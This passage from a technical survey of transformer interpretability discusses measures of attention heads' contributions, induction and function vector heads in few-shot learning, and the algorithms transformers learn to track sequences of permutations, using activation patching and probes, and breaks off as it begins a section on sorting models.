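Kobayashi and colleagues applied the measure to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. BERT puts large weights on its separator token, but the token's vectors were short, so it contributed little. Across heads and texts, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 for the separator, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support the 2019 suggestion by Clark and colleagues that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to do. So does the finding by Brunner and colleagues, mentioned earlier, that the peak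 on the separator disappears from effective attention.

Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and its vector length was 0.75, while rarity had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06). BERT thus seems to reduce the influence of common words through the value-output part, so an attention pattern wouldn't show this reduction.

Kobayashi and colleagues' measure removes one source of error but ignores the direction of each contribution, so a copying head and a negating head with otherwise identical maps would have the same scores. In the bracket tally described earlier, the two brackets in each matched pair make contributions of equal length that cancel, but the measure would still highlight both. Direct logit attribution shows which token a head supports by comparing the head's output with the direction that raises that token's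 logit. It captures only the head's direct effect on the model's output, so it would miss a position that the head passes on to a later head.

### Induction heads and function vector heads

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, which researchers call few-shot learning. After "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model may answer "late". An induction head can't produce this answer by copying, because "late" doesn't occur in the prompt.

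Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found another mechanism, in which certain heads write a vector that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Todd et al. called this a function vector. Adding it to the residual stream can make the model do the task without examples. A head that contributes to the vector might attend to "cold" and "short", as a copying head could, but pass on what the examples have in common.

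In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) asked which kind of head few-shot learning depends on. They gave two scores to each head in 12 models ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

The induction score comes from the attention pattern. The model reads 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and the score is the average weight that each token in the second half puts on the token after its first occurrence:

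$$S_{\text{ind}} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{i=1}^{50} A_{50+i,\;i+1}$$

A head with a fixed offset of 49 would also score highly, and the score doesn't depend on what the head writes.

The function vector score comes from an intervention:

1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites.
2. Shuffle the answers in a prompt for that task, so that its examples no longer show the task ("hot: short, tall: cold").
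3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from step 1.
4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

$$S_{\text{fv}} = P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, output replaced}) - P(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this score over many tasks, with 10 examples in each prompt. The score doesn't depend on where the head attends, so a head could in principle score highly on both measures.

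In seven of the 12 models, none of the top 2% of heads by one score were in the top 2% by the other. In the remaining five, 5 to 15% were. But the top heads by either score were usually around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so the two scores are clearly related.

The lack of overlap is limited evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct, because the top 2% contains few heads. It is a single head in the smallest model, which has 48, and about 20 in a model with 1,024. Their positions in the model and when they emerge in training are better evidence. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers. In the Pythia models, a family with public training checkpoints, induction heads emerged after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function vector heads after about 16,000.

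### Ablation with exclusion

Earlier ablation studies, including *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, found that removing induction heads damages few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt at first found something similar. They ranked heads by induction score and by function vector score, replaced the outputs of the top 1 to 20% in each ranking with averages, and tested the models on 19 tasks. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads, but less than removing function vector heads.

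This comparison is hard to interpret because the scores are related. Suppose few-shot learning depends on a single function vector head that also has a high induction score. Removing the top induction heads would remove it too, and the researcher would wrongly credit induction. The two groups overlap more as more heads are removed, and in Yin and Steinhardt's experiments the effects of the two ablations did become more alike.

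They therefore used ablation with exclusion. When removing induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function vector score, and when removing function vector heads, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still did a lot of damage, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

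So the earlier results probably came mostly from heads that were both induction heads and function vector heads. But the control is incomplete, because a function vector head at the 95th percentile for induction is outside the top 2%, and Yin and Steinhardt still removed it. Their results show that few-shot learning can survive without most of the strong induction heads, but some of the heads it needs may still use induction to a degree.

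Both kinds of ablation also replace the head's whole output, so they don't show which part of the head matters. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a related ablation that separates where a head looks from what it writes. It sets the value side of the most induction-like heads to zero and leaves their queries, keys and attention weights unchanged, so those heads keep the same attention pattern but no longer pass anything on.

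### A different measure, a different answer

Olsson and colleagues had reached their conclusion about induction heads with another measure. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt call this the token-loss difference:

$$\text{token-loss difference} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

A larger value means that the model benefits more from the extra context. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function vector heads did, although the difference was smaller in larger models. So the earlier work was at least partly right about what it had measured, but it had treated using a longer context and learning from examples as the same thing.

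*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) suggests why the two measures disagree. It used ablation with exclusion and measured the damage at each position in a text. Early in the text, though after the first few tokens, removing function vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads. The damage from removing function vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing.

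The token-loss difference doesn't measure damage that is the same at every position. If removing some heads raises the loss by 0.3 at both the 50th and the 500th token, the difference doesn't change, so those heads would look unimportant. If removing them raises the loss by 0.1 at the 50th token and 0.3 at the 500th, the difference falls by 0.2.

The same study found that the balance between induction heads and function vector heads depends on how the model is built. It compared an ordinary model with one that gained layers during training and one that ran some layers twice. The last two relied more on induction heads, which eventually mattered more than function vector heads for predicting later tokens. For few-shot learning, function vector heads still mattered more in all three models.

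### Heads that change during training

Yin and Steinhardt also followed individual heads through eight training checkpoints in seven Pythia models. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training. Their induction scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. No head changed in the opposite direction.

Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations. The first is that induction is a stepping stone: the model learns a simple way to use its context, then replaces it with a better one in the same heads. This fits the order in which the scores change, but some function vector heads never had a high induction score. The second is that these heads still do induction but have also taken on other jobs, which made their attention less concentrated and lowered their induction scores. Yin and Steinhardt think this is less likely because removing function vector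 heads outside the top 2% for induction did so much damage. That objection is weaker than it looks, because many of those heads may have had fairly high induction scores.

A direct test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function vector heads still develop. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) comes close to this test by comparing ordinary training with an alternative called HAPAX. Removing the top two previous-token heads, which induction heads rely on, brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX model's accuracy fell more gradually. Function vector heads also developed in the HAPAX model, and they were important for tasks that required more than copying from the prompt.

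### Writers and cancellers

Treating function vector heads as one group can hide opposite effects among them, like those of name movers and negative name movers, which partly offset each other. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, looked for such opposite effects in three Pythia models. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7", and the model had to label a fifth pair. Wang called heads that supported the right label "writers" and heads that opposed it "cancellers".

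Removing the cancellers improved accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six experiments (two groups of rules in each of three models). In one experiment, it also raised the log-probability of the right label relative to the wrong one by 0.29, while removing the writers lowered it by 0.25. Removing the cancellers and writers together had almost no effect, so ablating them only together would have made them seem unimportant.

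The two groups' attention patterns overlapped but were not the same. Writers put 34 to 52% of their attention weight on the example labels, and cancellers put 9 to 17 percentage points less there. To test whether the suppression depended on the value vectors, Wang shuffled them between positions while keeping the attention weights fixed. This removed 52 to 83% of the negative contribution of the strongest canceller in each experiment. Because the weights were fixed, the change came entirely from the values.

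The improvement in accuracy warrants caution. The models started at only 54.6 to 60.8% accuracy on questions with two possible answers. Replacing the cancellers' outputs with averages, rather than zeros, changed accuracy by −0.2 to +7.4 points. On one group of rules, replacing the writers' outputs with averages also improved accuracy in every model. The effects on the log-probabilities were more consistent. Wang also selected heads differently from Todd and colleagues, so it is unclear how many of these heads would count as function vector heads by the usual score.

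A head can also be a canceller on one task but not on another. In the smallest of the three models, one group of heads suppressed the right answer on the digit task but supported it when the task was to give opposites, where removing the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56.

### Passing on a role

If a function vector represents a task, the model must still work out that task from the examples. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, proposed an explanation of how it does this for one simple kind of task. They gave Llama 3 70B two examples of a pattern made from arbitrary tokens and had it complete a third. After "cat dog cat", "sun map sun" and "pen cup", the answer is "pen". The model got 95% of these right.

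Yang and colleagues argue that this takes three kinds of head. Symbol abstraction heads compute the role of each example's last word, which here is "same as the first word". Symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the last word of each example and pass on its role as the predicted role of the missing word. Retrieval heads then find the word with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

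Attention could mislead at the middle step, where the symbolic induction heads attend to "cat" and "sun". If they copied those words, they would promote the wrong answer. The proposed account requires them to pass on only the role.

To test this, Yang and colleagues ran the model on one prompt and inserted a head's output from another, a use of activation patching known as causal mediation analysis. They chose pairs of prompts for which a role and a literal word lead to different answers. For the original prompt above, the predictions are:

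| Prompt that supplies the head's output | If the head passes on a role | If the head passes on a word |
|---|---|---|
| dog cat cat, map sun sun, cup pen | cup | pen |
| cat dog cat, sun map sun, cup pen | pen | cup |

In the first row, the answer to the other prompt is also "pen", but this time because the last word matches the second word. A head that passes on this role should make the model answer "cup" to the original prompt. In the second row, the rule is the same but the answer is "cup", so only a head that passes on the word itself should change the prediction.

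Each head's score is the shift in logits towards the new answer. Let $\ell$ be a logit before the replacement and $\ell^*$ a logit after it, with $y$ the original answer and $y^*$ the one the hypothesis predicts:

$$s = (\ell^*_{y^*} - \ell^*_{y}) - (\ell_{y^*} - \ell_{y})$$

Heads in the middle layers scored high on the first test at the end of the prompt, as expected of symbolic induction heads. Heads in later layers scored high on the second test, as expected of retrieval heads. Removing the top heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero, while removing low-scoring heads in the same layers did not.

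Yang and colleagues then checked whether the symbolic induction heads were just ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the causal mediation score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the prefix-matching score, which they measured from attention on repeated random tokens, and 0.82 with a function vector score. They concluded that symbolic induction heads are separate from ordinary induction heads and essentially the same as function vector heads.

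Yin and Steinhardt avoided relying on correlations across all heads because most heads score low on everything. A weak overall correlation, such as 0.13, could therefore coexist with some overlap among the top heads, as in their own results. The two measures behind the 0.82 correlation both come from replacing head outputs on the same pattern task, whereas the prefix-matching score comes from attention on a different kind of text. Some of the difference between 0.13 and 0.82 could therefore reflect how Yang and colleagues measured the heads.

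Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested the link by intervention. She built a function vector for each pattern in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model, and added it to prompts with no examples, then removed one kind of head at a time:

| Condition | Last word repeats the first | Last word repeats the second |
|---|---|---|
| No function vector | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
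| Added, symbolic induction heads removed | 65% | 89% |
| Added, retrieval heads removed | 13% | 29% |

The function vector could fully replace the symbolic induction heads for one pattern and partly for the other, but it needed the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a word. This is stronger evidence than a correlation. But Wessel built the vector from 29 heads, only seven of which were among the symbolic induction heads she removed, and she multiplied it by 25 before adding it. The result shows that the vector can replace those heads, but not that it consists only of their output.

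The heads may not pass on only a role either. Yang and colleagues found traces of the specific words in the outputs of symbolic induction heads. Wessel transplanted these heads' outputs from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one, using either the same words in both prompts or entirely different ones. In Llama 3.1 8B, different words worked about as well as the same words. For the first pattern, different words had 69% of the effect of the same words in Gemma and 52% in Qwen 3 4B. In those two models, the heads seem to pass on the role along with something about the words.

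## Four algorithms for tracking a sequence of rearrangements

The rival algorithms in the last two sections differed in what single heads, or small groups of heads, look for and pass on, but rivals can also differ in how they organise the work of a whole network. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how transformers keep track of objects as they are repeatedly rearranged. They set out four algorithms a transformer might use and the signature each should have, then compared these with trained models.

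### The task

Three objects, X, Y and Z, stand in a row. The model reads a sequence of actions that rearrange them, and after each action it has to output the current order. There are six possible actions. One does nothing, and the others are:

| Action | Effect | XYZ becomes | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Swaps the first two places | YXZ | odd |
| R | Swaps the last two places | XZY | odd |
| O | Swaps the outer two places | ZYX | odd |
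| F | Moves each object forward one place, and the last to the front | ZXY | even |
| B | Moves each object back one place, and the first to the end | YZX | even |

These actions are called permutations, and carrying out one after another is called composing them. The permutations of $n$ objects form the group $S_n$. Li and colleagues used $S_3$, which has 6 permutations, and $S_5$, which has 120. They chose this task because many other problems, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to composing permutations of five objects.

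A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps and even otherwise. F takes two swaps, so it is even. The parity of a whole sequence depends only on how many of its actions are odd. If $\epsilon(a_i)$ is 1 for an odd action and 0 for an even one, the parity of the state $s_t$ after $t$ actions is

$$\epsilon(s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \epsilon(a_i) \bmod 2$$

A model can therefore find the parity by counting the odd actions, regardless of their order, and so rule out half of the possible arrangements. For instance, the sequence L F R L B R F L contains five odd actions, so it must end in XZY, YXZ or ZYX.

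### One action at a time, or in blocks

The sequential algorithm composes the actions one by one, from left to right. For the eight actions above, the model's layers would hold the following. Layer 0 is the input, single letters are actions that still need composing, and three letters are a finished arrangement.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | YXZ | F | R | L | B | R | F | L |
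| 1 | YXZ | ZYX | R | L | B | R | F | L |
| 2 | YXZ | ZYX | ZXY | L | B | R | F | L |
| 3 | YXZ | ZYX | ZXY | XZY | B | R | F | L |
| … | | | | | | | | |
| 7 | YXZ | ZYX | ZXY | XZY | ZYX | ZXY | YZX | ZYX |

Each layer finishes one more position, so the last one has to wait for layer 7.

The associative algorithm uses the fact that composition is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't matter: $a_1a_2a_3a_4 = (a_1a_2)(a_3a_4)$. At every position, the first layer composes the current action with the previous one. The second layer composes two such pairs, and the third composes two blocks of four:

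| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | YXZ | F | R | L | B | R | F | L |
| 1 | YXZ | ZYX | O | F | R | L | L | R |
| 2 | YXZ | ZYX | ZXY | XZY | F | R | F | B |
| 3 | YXZ | ZYX | ZXY | XZY | ZYX | ZXY | YZX | ZYX |

At position 8, for example, F followed by L has the same effect as R, so layer 1 holds R. Layer 2 adds the pair that ends at position 6, which has the same effect as L. L followed by R is B, so layer 2 holds B. Layer 3 adds the first four actions, which turned XYZ into XZY, and applying B to XZY gives ZYX.

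The model gets the same answers, but it never holds the arrangement after five, six or seven actions on the way to the arrangement after eight. It also needs far fewer layers, because composing 100 actions takes 99 layers one at a time but 7 in blocks. Pythia-160M, the model that Li and colleagues mostly used, has 12 layers, so the sequential algorithm was a realistic alternative only on short sequences. The model could not have run it on a whole training sequence unless each layer composed several actions.

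### Counting first

The parallel algorithm takes the same number of layers however long the sequence is. Li and colleagues point out that $S_3$ allows this because one can keep track of swaps and rotations separately. One version works as follows. Write every action as F repeated $k$ times (0, 1 or 2), followed by L either once ($e=1$) or not at all ($e=0$). R, for instance, is F followed by L, so it has $k=1$ and $e=1$. An L reverses the direction of all the rotations that come after it, so the whole sequence amounts to

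$$k = \sum_i (-1)^{e_1+\dots+e_{i-1}}\,k_i \bmod 3, \qquad e = \sum_i e_i \bmod 2$$

In the example, the values of $k_i$ are 0, 1, 1, 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their signed sum is −4, which is 2 modulo 3, and $e$ is 1. Two rotations and an L turn XYZ into ZYX, as before. A network can compute the parity at every position in one stage and the signed sum in another. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022) shows that transformers can compute parity in a fixed number of layers, by constructing one with two layers and two heads that works for strings of any length.

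No fixed-depth method is known for $S_5$, and most complexity theorists doubt that one exists. So the parallel algorithm, too, was a plausible alternative for only part of the task.

The parity-associative algorithm combines the last two ideas. Early layers find the parity by counting, and later layers find the rest of the answer, which Li and colleagues call the parity complement, by composing blocks. With three objects, $k$ could serve as the complement, since parity leaves three arrangements and $k$ picks one of them. Composing two blocks would then require the parity of the first block as well:

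$$k_{\text{both}} = k_{\text{first}} + (-1)^{e_{\text{first}}}\, k_{\text{second}} \bmod 3$$

Li and colleagues leave this step open in their description of the algorithm, because different training runs seemed to learn different complements.

The other three algorithms come from existing literature, but Li and colleagues knew of no earlier proposal for this one. They may well have got the idea from the models' behaviour. If so, it wasn't a candidate before they examined the models, and the original list would have contained only one algorithm that fits into 12 layers for $S_5$.

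### The predicted signatures

Their main method is prefix patching, a form of activation patching. They take a clean sequence and a corrupted one that differs only in its first action. They run the model on the corrupted sequence but at one layer replace the residual stream vectors at every position up to $t$ with those from the clean run. If the model then gives the clean answer, those positions still contained information the answer depended on.

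Let $\hat y$ be the model's answer to the clean sequence $x$ and $\hat y'$ its answer to the corrupted sequence $x'$. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \log p(\hat y) - \log p(\hat y')$$

and the normalised logit difference compares the patched run with the two others:

$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\mathrm{LD}(x' \text{ with clean prefix}) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}{\mathrm{LD}(x) - \mathrm{LD}(x')}$$

NLD is 1 if patching fully restores the clean answer and 0 if patching has no effect. For example, if LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 after patching, NLD is 0.5.

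The two tables of layers predict how long the restored prefix must be at each layer. At layer 0, only position 1 differs between the two runs, so restoring that position is enough. In the associative algorithm, the first action reaches the final answer through position 2 at layer 1, position 4 at layer 2 and position 8 at layer 3, so the prefix must double in length at each layer. In the sequential algorithm, it must grow by only one position per layer.

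Li and colleagues also trained linear probes at each layer to read either the full state or just its parity from the last token's vector. Their predictions were:

| Algorithm | Prefix needed to restore the answer | State probe | Parity probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Grows by one position per layer | Accuracy rises linearly with depth | Rises linearly or stays flat |
| Parallel | Short up to a fixed layer, then the whole sequence | Perfect from a fixed layer | Perfect from a fixed layer |
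| Associative | Doubles with each layer | Rises exponentially | Rises exponentially or stays flat |
| Parity-associative | Doubles if both answers have the same parity; otherwise like parallel | Rises exponentially | Perfect from a fixed early layer |

A linear parity probe can fail where a linear state probe succeeds, even though the state determines the parity, because a linear probe can only draw a straight boundary. Suppose a model places the six arrangements at the corners of a hexagon, alternating odd and even. A probe can pick out each corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones. *PermuFormer* (2026) found a similar gap in a model trained on permutations. Linear probes could recover the number of out-of-order pairs from the model's first representation of the prompt, but not whether that number was odd or even. A failed parity probe is therefore poor evidence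 that the information is missing. A parity probe that succeeds several layers before the state probe is more informative.

### What the models did

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 actions for each group and trained on 90% of them. They used Pythia and GPT-2 models of several sizes, some already trained on ordinary text and others starting from random weights.

On both $S_3$ and $S_5$, some models had the patching signature of the associative algorithm and others had that of the parity-associative algorithm. The other two algorithms did not appear. Changing only the order of the training data could change which algorithm a model learned. The probes agreed with the patching in every case. In the parity-associative models trained on $S_3$, a state probe put about a third of its probability on the right answer after roughly two layers, as expected if it could detect only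 the parity.

Two further kinds of patching supported the block-by-block part of both algorithms. Li and colleagues first replaced a stretch of vectors just before the last token with zeros. The length of the stretch they could delete this way without affecting the answer grew exponentially with layer depth. When they deleted one position at a time, nearly every position mattered in the early layers, but in later layers the positions that mattered were further and further apart.

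The models showed neither the sequential nor the parallel signature. The absence of the parallel signature on $S_3$ is informative because the models had enough layers to run that algorithm. This result agrees with *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024), which found that transformers needed more layers to compose longer sequences, even for a group for which a fixed number may be enough in theory. Either transformers cannot express the fixed-depth solution for that group, or they have trouble learning it.

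### Why averaging hides the difference

In a parity-associative model, whether patching restores the answer depends on whether the clean and corrupted answers have the same parity. At a middle layer, after the model has computed the parity but before it has finished the complement, the last token's vector contains the parity of the corrupted sequence. Prefix patching doesn't change that vector unless the prefix is the whole sequence.

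If both answers are odd, a long enough prefix restores the complement, so the model gives the clean answer and NLD is close to 1. If one is odd and the other even, the same prefix can restore the complement but not the parity, so the model can't fully recover the clean answer.

Averaging the two cases gives a region where NLD is about 0.5. That average is ambiguous, because a model that stored copies of the needed information both inside and outside the prefix might give 0.5 on every pair. Li and colleagues therefore plotted same-parity and opposite-parity pairs separately. Both showed the same exponential curve in associative models, but in parity-associative models only the same-parity pairs did, and the opposite-parity pairs changed fairly abruptly around layers 3 to 5.

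The separation isn't perfect, because patching some prefixes in opposite-parity pairs moved the model part of the way towards the clean answer. This makes sense if the patched model has the clean complement and the corrupted parity, and so prefers a third arrangement. NLD compares only the clean and corrupted answers, so it can take an in-between value when the model gives neither. Li and colleagues found that patching in this region led to predictions with the wrong parity, which supports their interpretation better than the NLD value does.

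### How far attention would have got

Li and colleagues also looked for parity heads, which attend to odd actions. They scored each head by the share of sequence lengths (5 to 80 for $S_3$, 5 to 50 for $S_5$) at which it put significantly more weight on odd actions than on even ones. The highest-scoring heads were:

| Model | Highest score | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| $S_3$, parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
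| $S_3$, associative | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| $S_5$, parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| $S_5$, associative | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The parity heads were all in the first few layers. Some attended to odd actions only in the middle of the sequence or only near its end.

These attention-based scores are enough to sort the models into two groups without patching or probing. But a researcher would need to suspect that parity matters before thinking to compute them, because the input doesn't label tokens as odd. On $S_5$, a researcher without that hypothesis would see a head attending to 60 of the 120 possible tokens for no obvious reason.

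The parallel algorithm also computes parity, so it could have the same parity heads, and for $S_3$ an attention pattern concentrated on odd actions can't rule it out. The pattern also doesn't explain how the model counts those actions. As in the bracket tally, averaging identical contributions gives the same result for five odd actions as for six, so the model must get the number from something else, such as position information or a start token. Li and colleagues didn't remove the parity heads to test whether the models' answers depend on them.

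In associative models, attention became sparser in later layers and formed a tree, with each layer reaching further back, as the algorithm predicts. In the eight-action example, position 8 would attend one position back in the first layer, then two back, then four. To make the tree visible, Li and colleagues kept only connections that had a weight above 0.95, were among the strongest at both ends, and led to the final token. Some branches still crossed or duplicated one another, which they attribute to several overlapping trees. The tree is weak evidence for telling associative models from parity-associative ones, because parity-associative models should also need a tree to compose their complements, although Li and colleagues describe it as a feature of associative models. A tree also doesn't show what the model computes at each branch.

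The parity heads separate the two groups of models, but most of the evidence about what each group does comes from the other methods. By the likelihood ratio introduced earlier, an early parity head is strong evidence for the parity-associative algorithm over the associative one, but almost no evidence for it over the parallel one. Patching can distinguish the parity-associative algorithm from the parallel one, because the required prefix should double only in algorithms that compose blocks.

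### Errors and longer sequences

The models also made different mistakes, which are visible from their outputs alone. Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which accuracy fell below 98%, separately for the full state and for its parity. In associative models, the two lengths were the same. Parity-associative models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the full state right.

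The two kinds of model also differed during training. Parity-associative models learned the parity over all 100 positions before they learned the states, while associative models improved on both together. The associative models tended to converge faster and handle long sequences better.

The errors show that a parity-associative model computes parity partly independently of everything else. They don't show that it computes the rest by composing blocks, because a model that computed parity and had memorised the complement for short sequences would make similar mistakes.

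Even on parity, a transformer that counts odd actions with attention loses accuracy on sequences longer than those it was trained on. van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd. After training on short sequences, some of these networks were accurate at every length tested, up to 10,000. They had in effect learned a two-state machine that switches whenever a one arrives. The transformer has no such machine, so its loss of accuracy is unsurprising.

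### Steering a model to one solution

Model size had little effect on which algorithm a model learned. GPT-2 models learned the associative and parity-associative algorithms about equally often, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative algorithm otherwise.

Li and colleagues could also choose the outcome by giving a model another task first:

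- Predicting only the parity of a sequence made models learn the parity-associative algorithm. It even worked on pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tended towards the associative one.
- Predicting the next token in artificial documents, in which some actions occurred together more often than others, made models that started from random weights learn the associative algorithm every time. A second set of documents with different statistics had the same effect.
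- Predicting the next token in completely random documents made no difference.

Adding a penalty that forced an early layer to encode parity also produced parity-associative models. When training started with short sequences and gradually lengthened them, two of five GPT-2 models became associative and the other three became parity-associative. The two kinds already differed when training moved from 25 actions to 50, because only the associative models could handle the longer sequences immediately.

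Teaching a model parity moved it from one group to the other, which is good evidence that early parity computation separates the two groups. It is less clear why the artificial documents favoured the associative algorithm. For these comparisons, Li and colleagues classified models by their errors on sequences of different lengths after 10,000 training steps, without waiting for the patching and probing signatures to develop. The results therefore depend on the error patterns continuing to agree with those signatures.

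Li and colleagues call their signatures "necessary, but not sufficient", and expect the real mechanisms to be more complicated than either algorithm. Belinda Li made a stronger claim in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios*, saying that transformers "perform simulation by associative scan" (another name for composing in blocks). The evidence supports this claim for models trained on these sequences, but the paper leaves open whether it applies to ordinary language.

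### Sequential solutions after all

Later experiments have produced the sequential algorithm, mostly by changing the training or the architecture. The blog post *training a transformer to compose one step per layer* describes an eight-layer transformer trained on sequences of up to six elements from a group with the same structure as $S_3$. The model was trained first only on its final answer, then on every token, and longer sequences had more weight in the data. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the vectors in earlier layers, showed intermediate results appearing in later layers as the sequence went on. Removing the vectors at the layers where the sequential algorithm needs them destroyed accuracy. The algorithm was not purely sequential, since two pairs of results appeared at the same layer, and not every training run produced it.

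The training objective may explain part of the difference from Li and colleagues, who trained their models to output the correct state after every action. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (2025) also notes this feature of their setup. In the blog post's first phase, the objective did not constrain how the model used the earlier positions.

When the same author trained on every token from the beginning, no intermediate results appeared, and the model began to settle on the right answer by layer 3. The author concluded that it had memorised a table of all $6^6 = 46{,}656$ sequences. A lookup table would be a fifth candidate, realistic for six actions but not for 100. But the associative algorithm would have much the same timing, because composing six elements in blocks also takes three layers. It requires some intermediate results, but the logit lens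 would miss them if the model stored them in a different form from its answers. Withholding some sequences from training would be a better test, because a lookup table would have no entries for them.

Architecture also matters. A looped transformer repeats one block of layers, which should make it easier to learn a repeated step. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) gave looped and ordinary transformers a single permutation of 16 points and asked which point they would reach after following it for a given number of hops. A looped model with four layers applied eight times solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer model trained the same way never did, although it succeeded in four of five runs with a lower learning rate.

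Probes suggested that the two kinds of model reached the answer differently. On four-hop questions, the intermediate points became readable one after another in the looped model, a few layers apart. In the ordinary model, they all became readable between layers 26 and 30. The probes read only the position just before the answer, so the ordinary model may have done earlier work at other positions. Patching indicated that the looped model used the intermediate points. When Sesodia and colleagues trained the ordinary model to predict the next token from some of its middle layers as well, the intermediate points became readable gradually in that model too.

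In a concurrent study cited by Sesodia and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found that looped models work through a fixed number of positions in each loop. The models had to compose many different permutations, which is harder than following one permutation repeatedly.

Models can also compose rearrangements one at a time, writing down each intermediate state. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) patched a transformer that did this for a group of 60 permutations of five objects. Nearly the same components mattered at every step: the first MLP layer at the position of the next action, and late MLP layers at the last position. The model could reuse them because each written state became part of its input.

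### Scope of the two-algorithm account

Theory gives some support to the block-by-block solution. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) shows that multilayer networks can compose $k$ elements in about $\log k$ layers, while recurrent networks need $k$ steps and two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with $k$. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, two-layer networks learn the mathematical components of such a task one at a time. Parity is one of these components for $S_3$ and $S_5$, which could help explain why some models learn it first. However, the proof doesn't cover transformers, and the associative models of Li and colleagues learned parity and state together.

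Seven layers are enough for 100 actions, but a sequence twice as long needs eight. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, therefore count the result among the clever solutions that models with limited depth find for sequences of limited length, and argue that no such model can track an arbitrary changing state indefinitely. The models' accuracy also dropped steeply not far beyond the training length, at lengths the algorithm should handle. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) instead built the block-by-block procedure into the architecture, and the resulting model had a very low error rate on $S_5$ sequences much longer than those in training.

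The strongest challenge to extending the account to language comes from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* by Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026). They gave pretrained models English descriptions of seven boxes and their contents, followed by instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and then had the models complete "Box 1 contains the".

In CodeLlama-13B, linear probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in the box being asked about with an accuracy of nearly 0.9, where chance is about 0.5. Probes for which box each object was in had an accuracy below 0.3, so the model didn't seem to maintain the state of all the boxes. It also didn't seem to update the one box step by step, because the box's earlier contents were not easier to decode in earlier layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant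 objects from all over the text at once, after reading the question. To handle removals, it marks an object as one not to mention. Because the mark isn't tied to a particular box, Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of error, which they then found in the models' answers.

This procedure differs from all four algorithms. Like the parallel algorithm, it gathers everything at once, but it retrieves and suppresses names instead of composing actions. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models can do this because the instructions name the objects they affect. An action such as L moves whatever is in the first two places, so a model that only looked up names would have nothing to retrieve.

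## Sorting and graph search

The steps of textbook algorithms for sorting and graph search should be easy to recognise in an attention pattern, but finding the expected pattern doesn't establish which algorithm a model uses. Selection sort repeatedly picks the smallest number it hasn't yet written down, so a transformer that sorts this way should attend from each number it writes to the next larger one. A transformer that searches for a route should attend to the places along it. Researchers have found both patterns, but models with the first can sort in different ways, and the second has several explanations besides the textbook searches.

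### Two kinds of sorting model

In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and no position encoding to sort 16 different whole numbers. Each model reads the numbers in random order, followed by a separator, and then writes them from smallest to largest. For example, after "7, 3, 12, 4" and the separator, it should write "3, 4, 7, 12".

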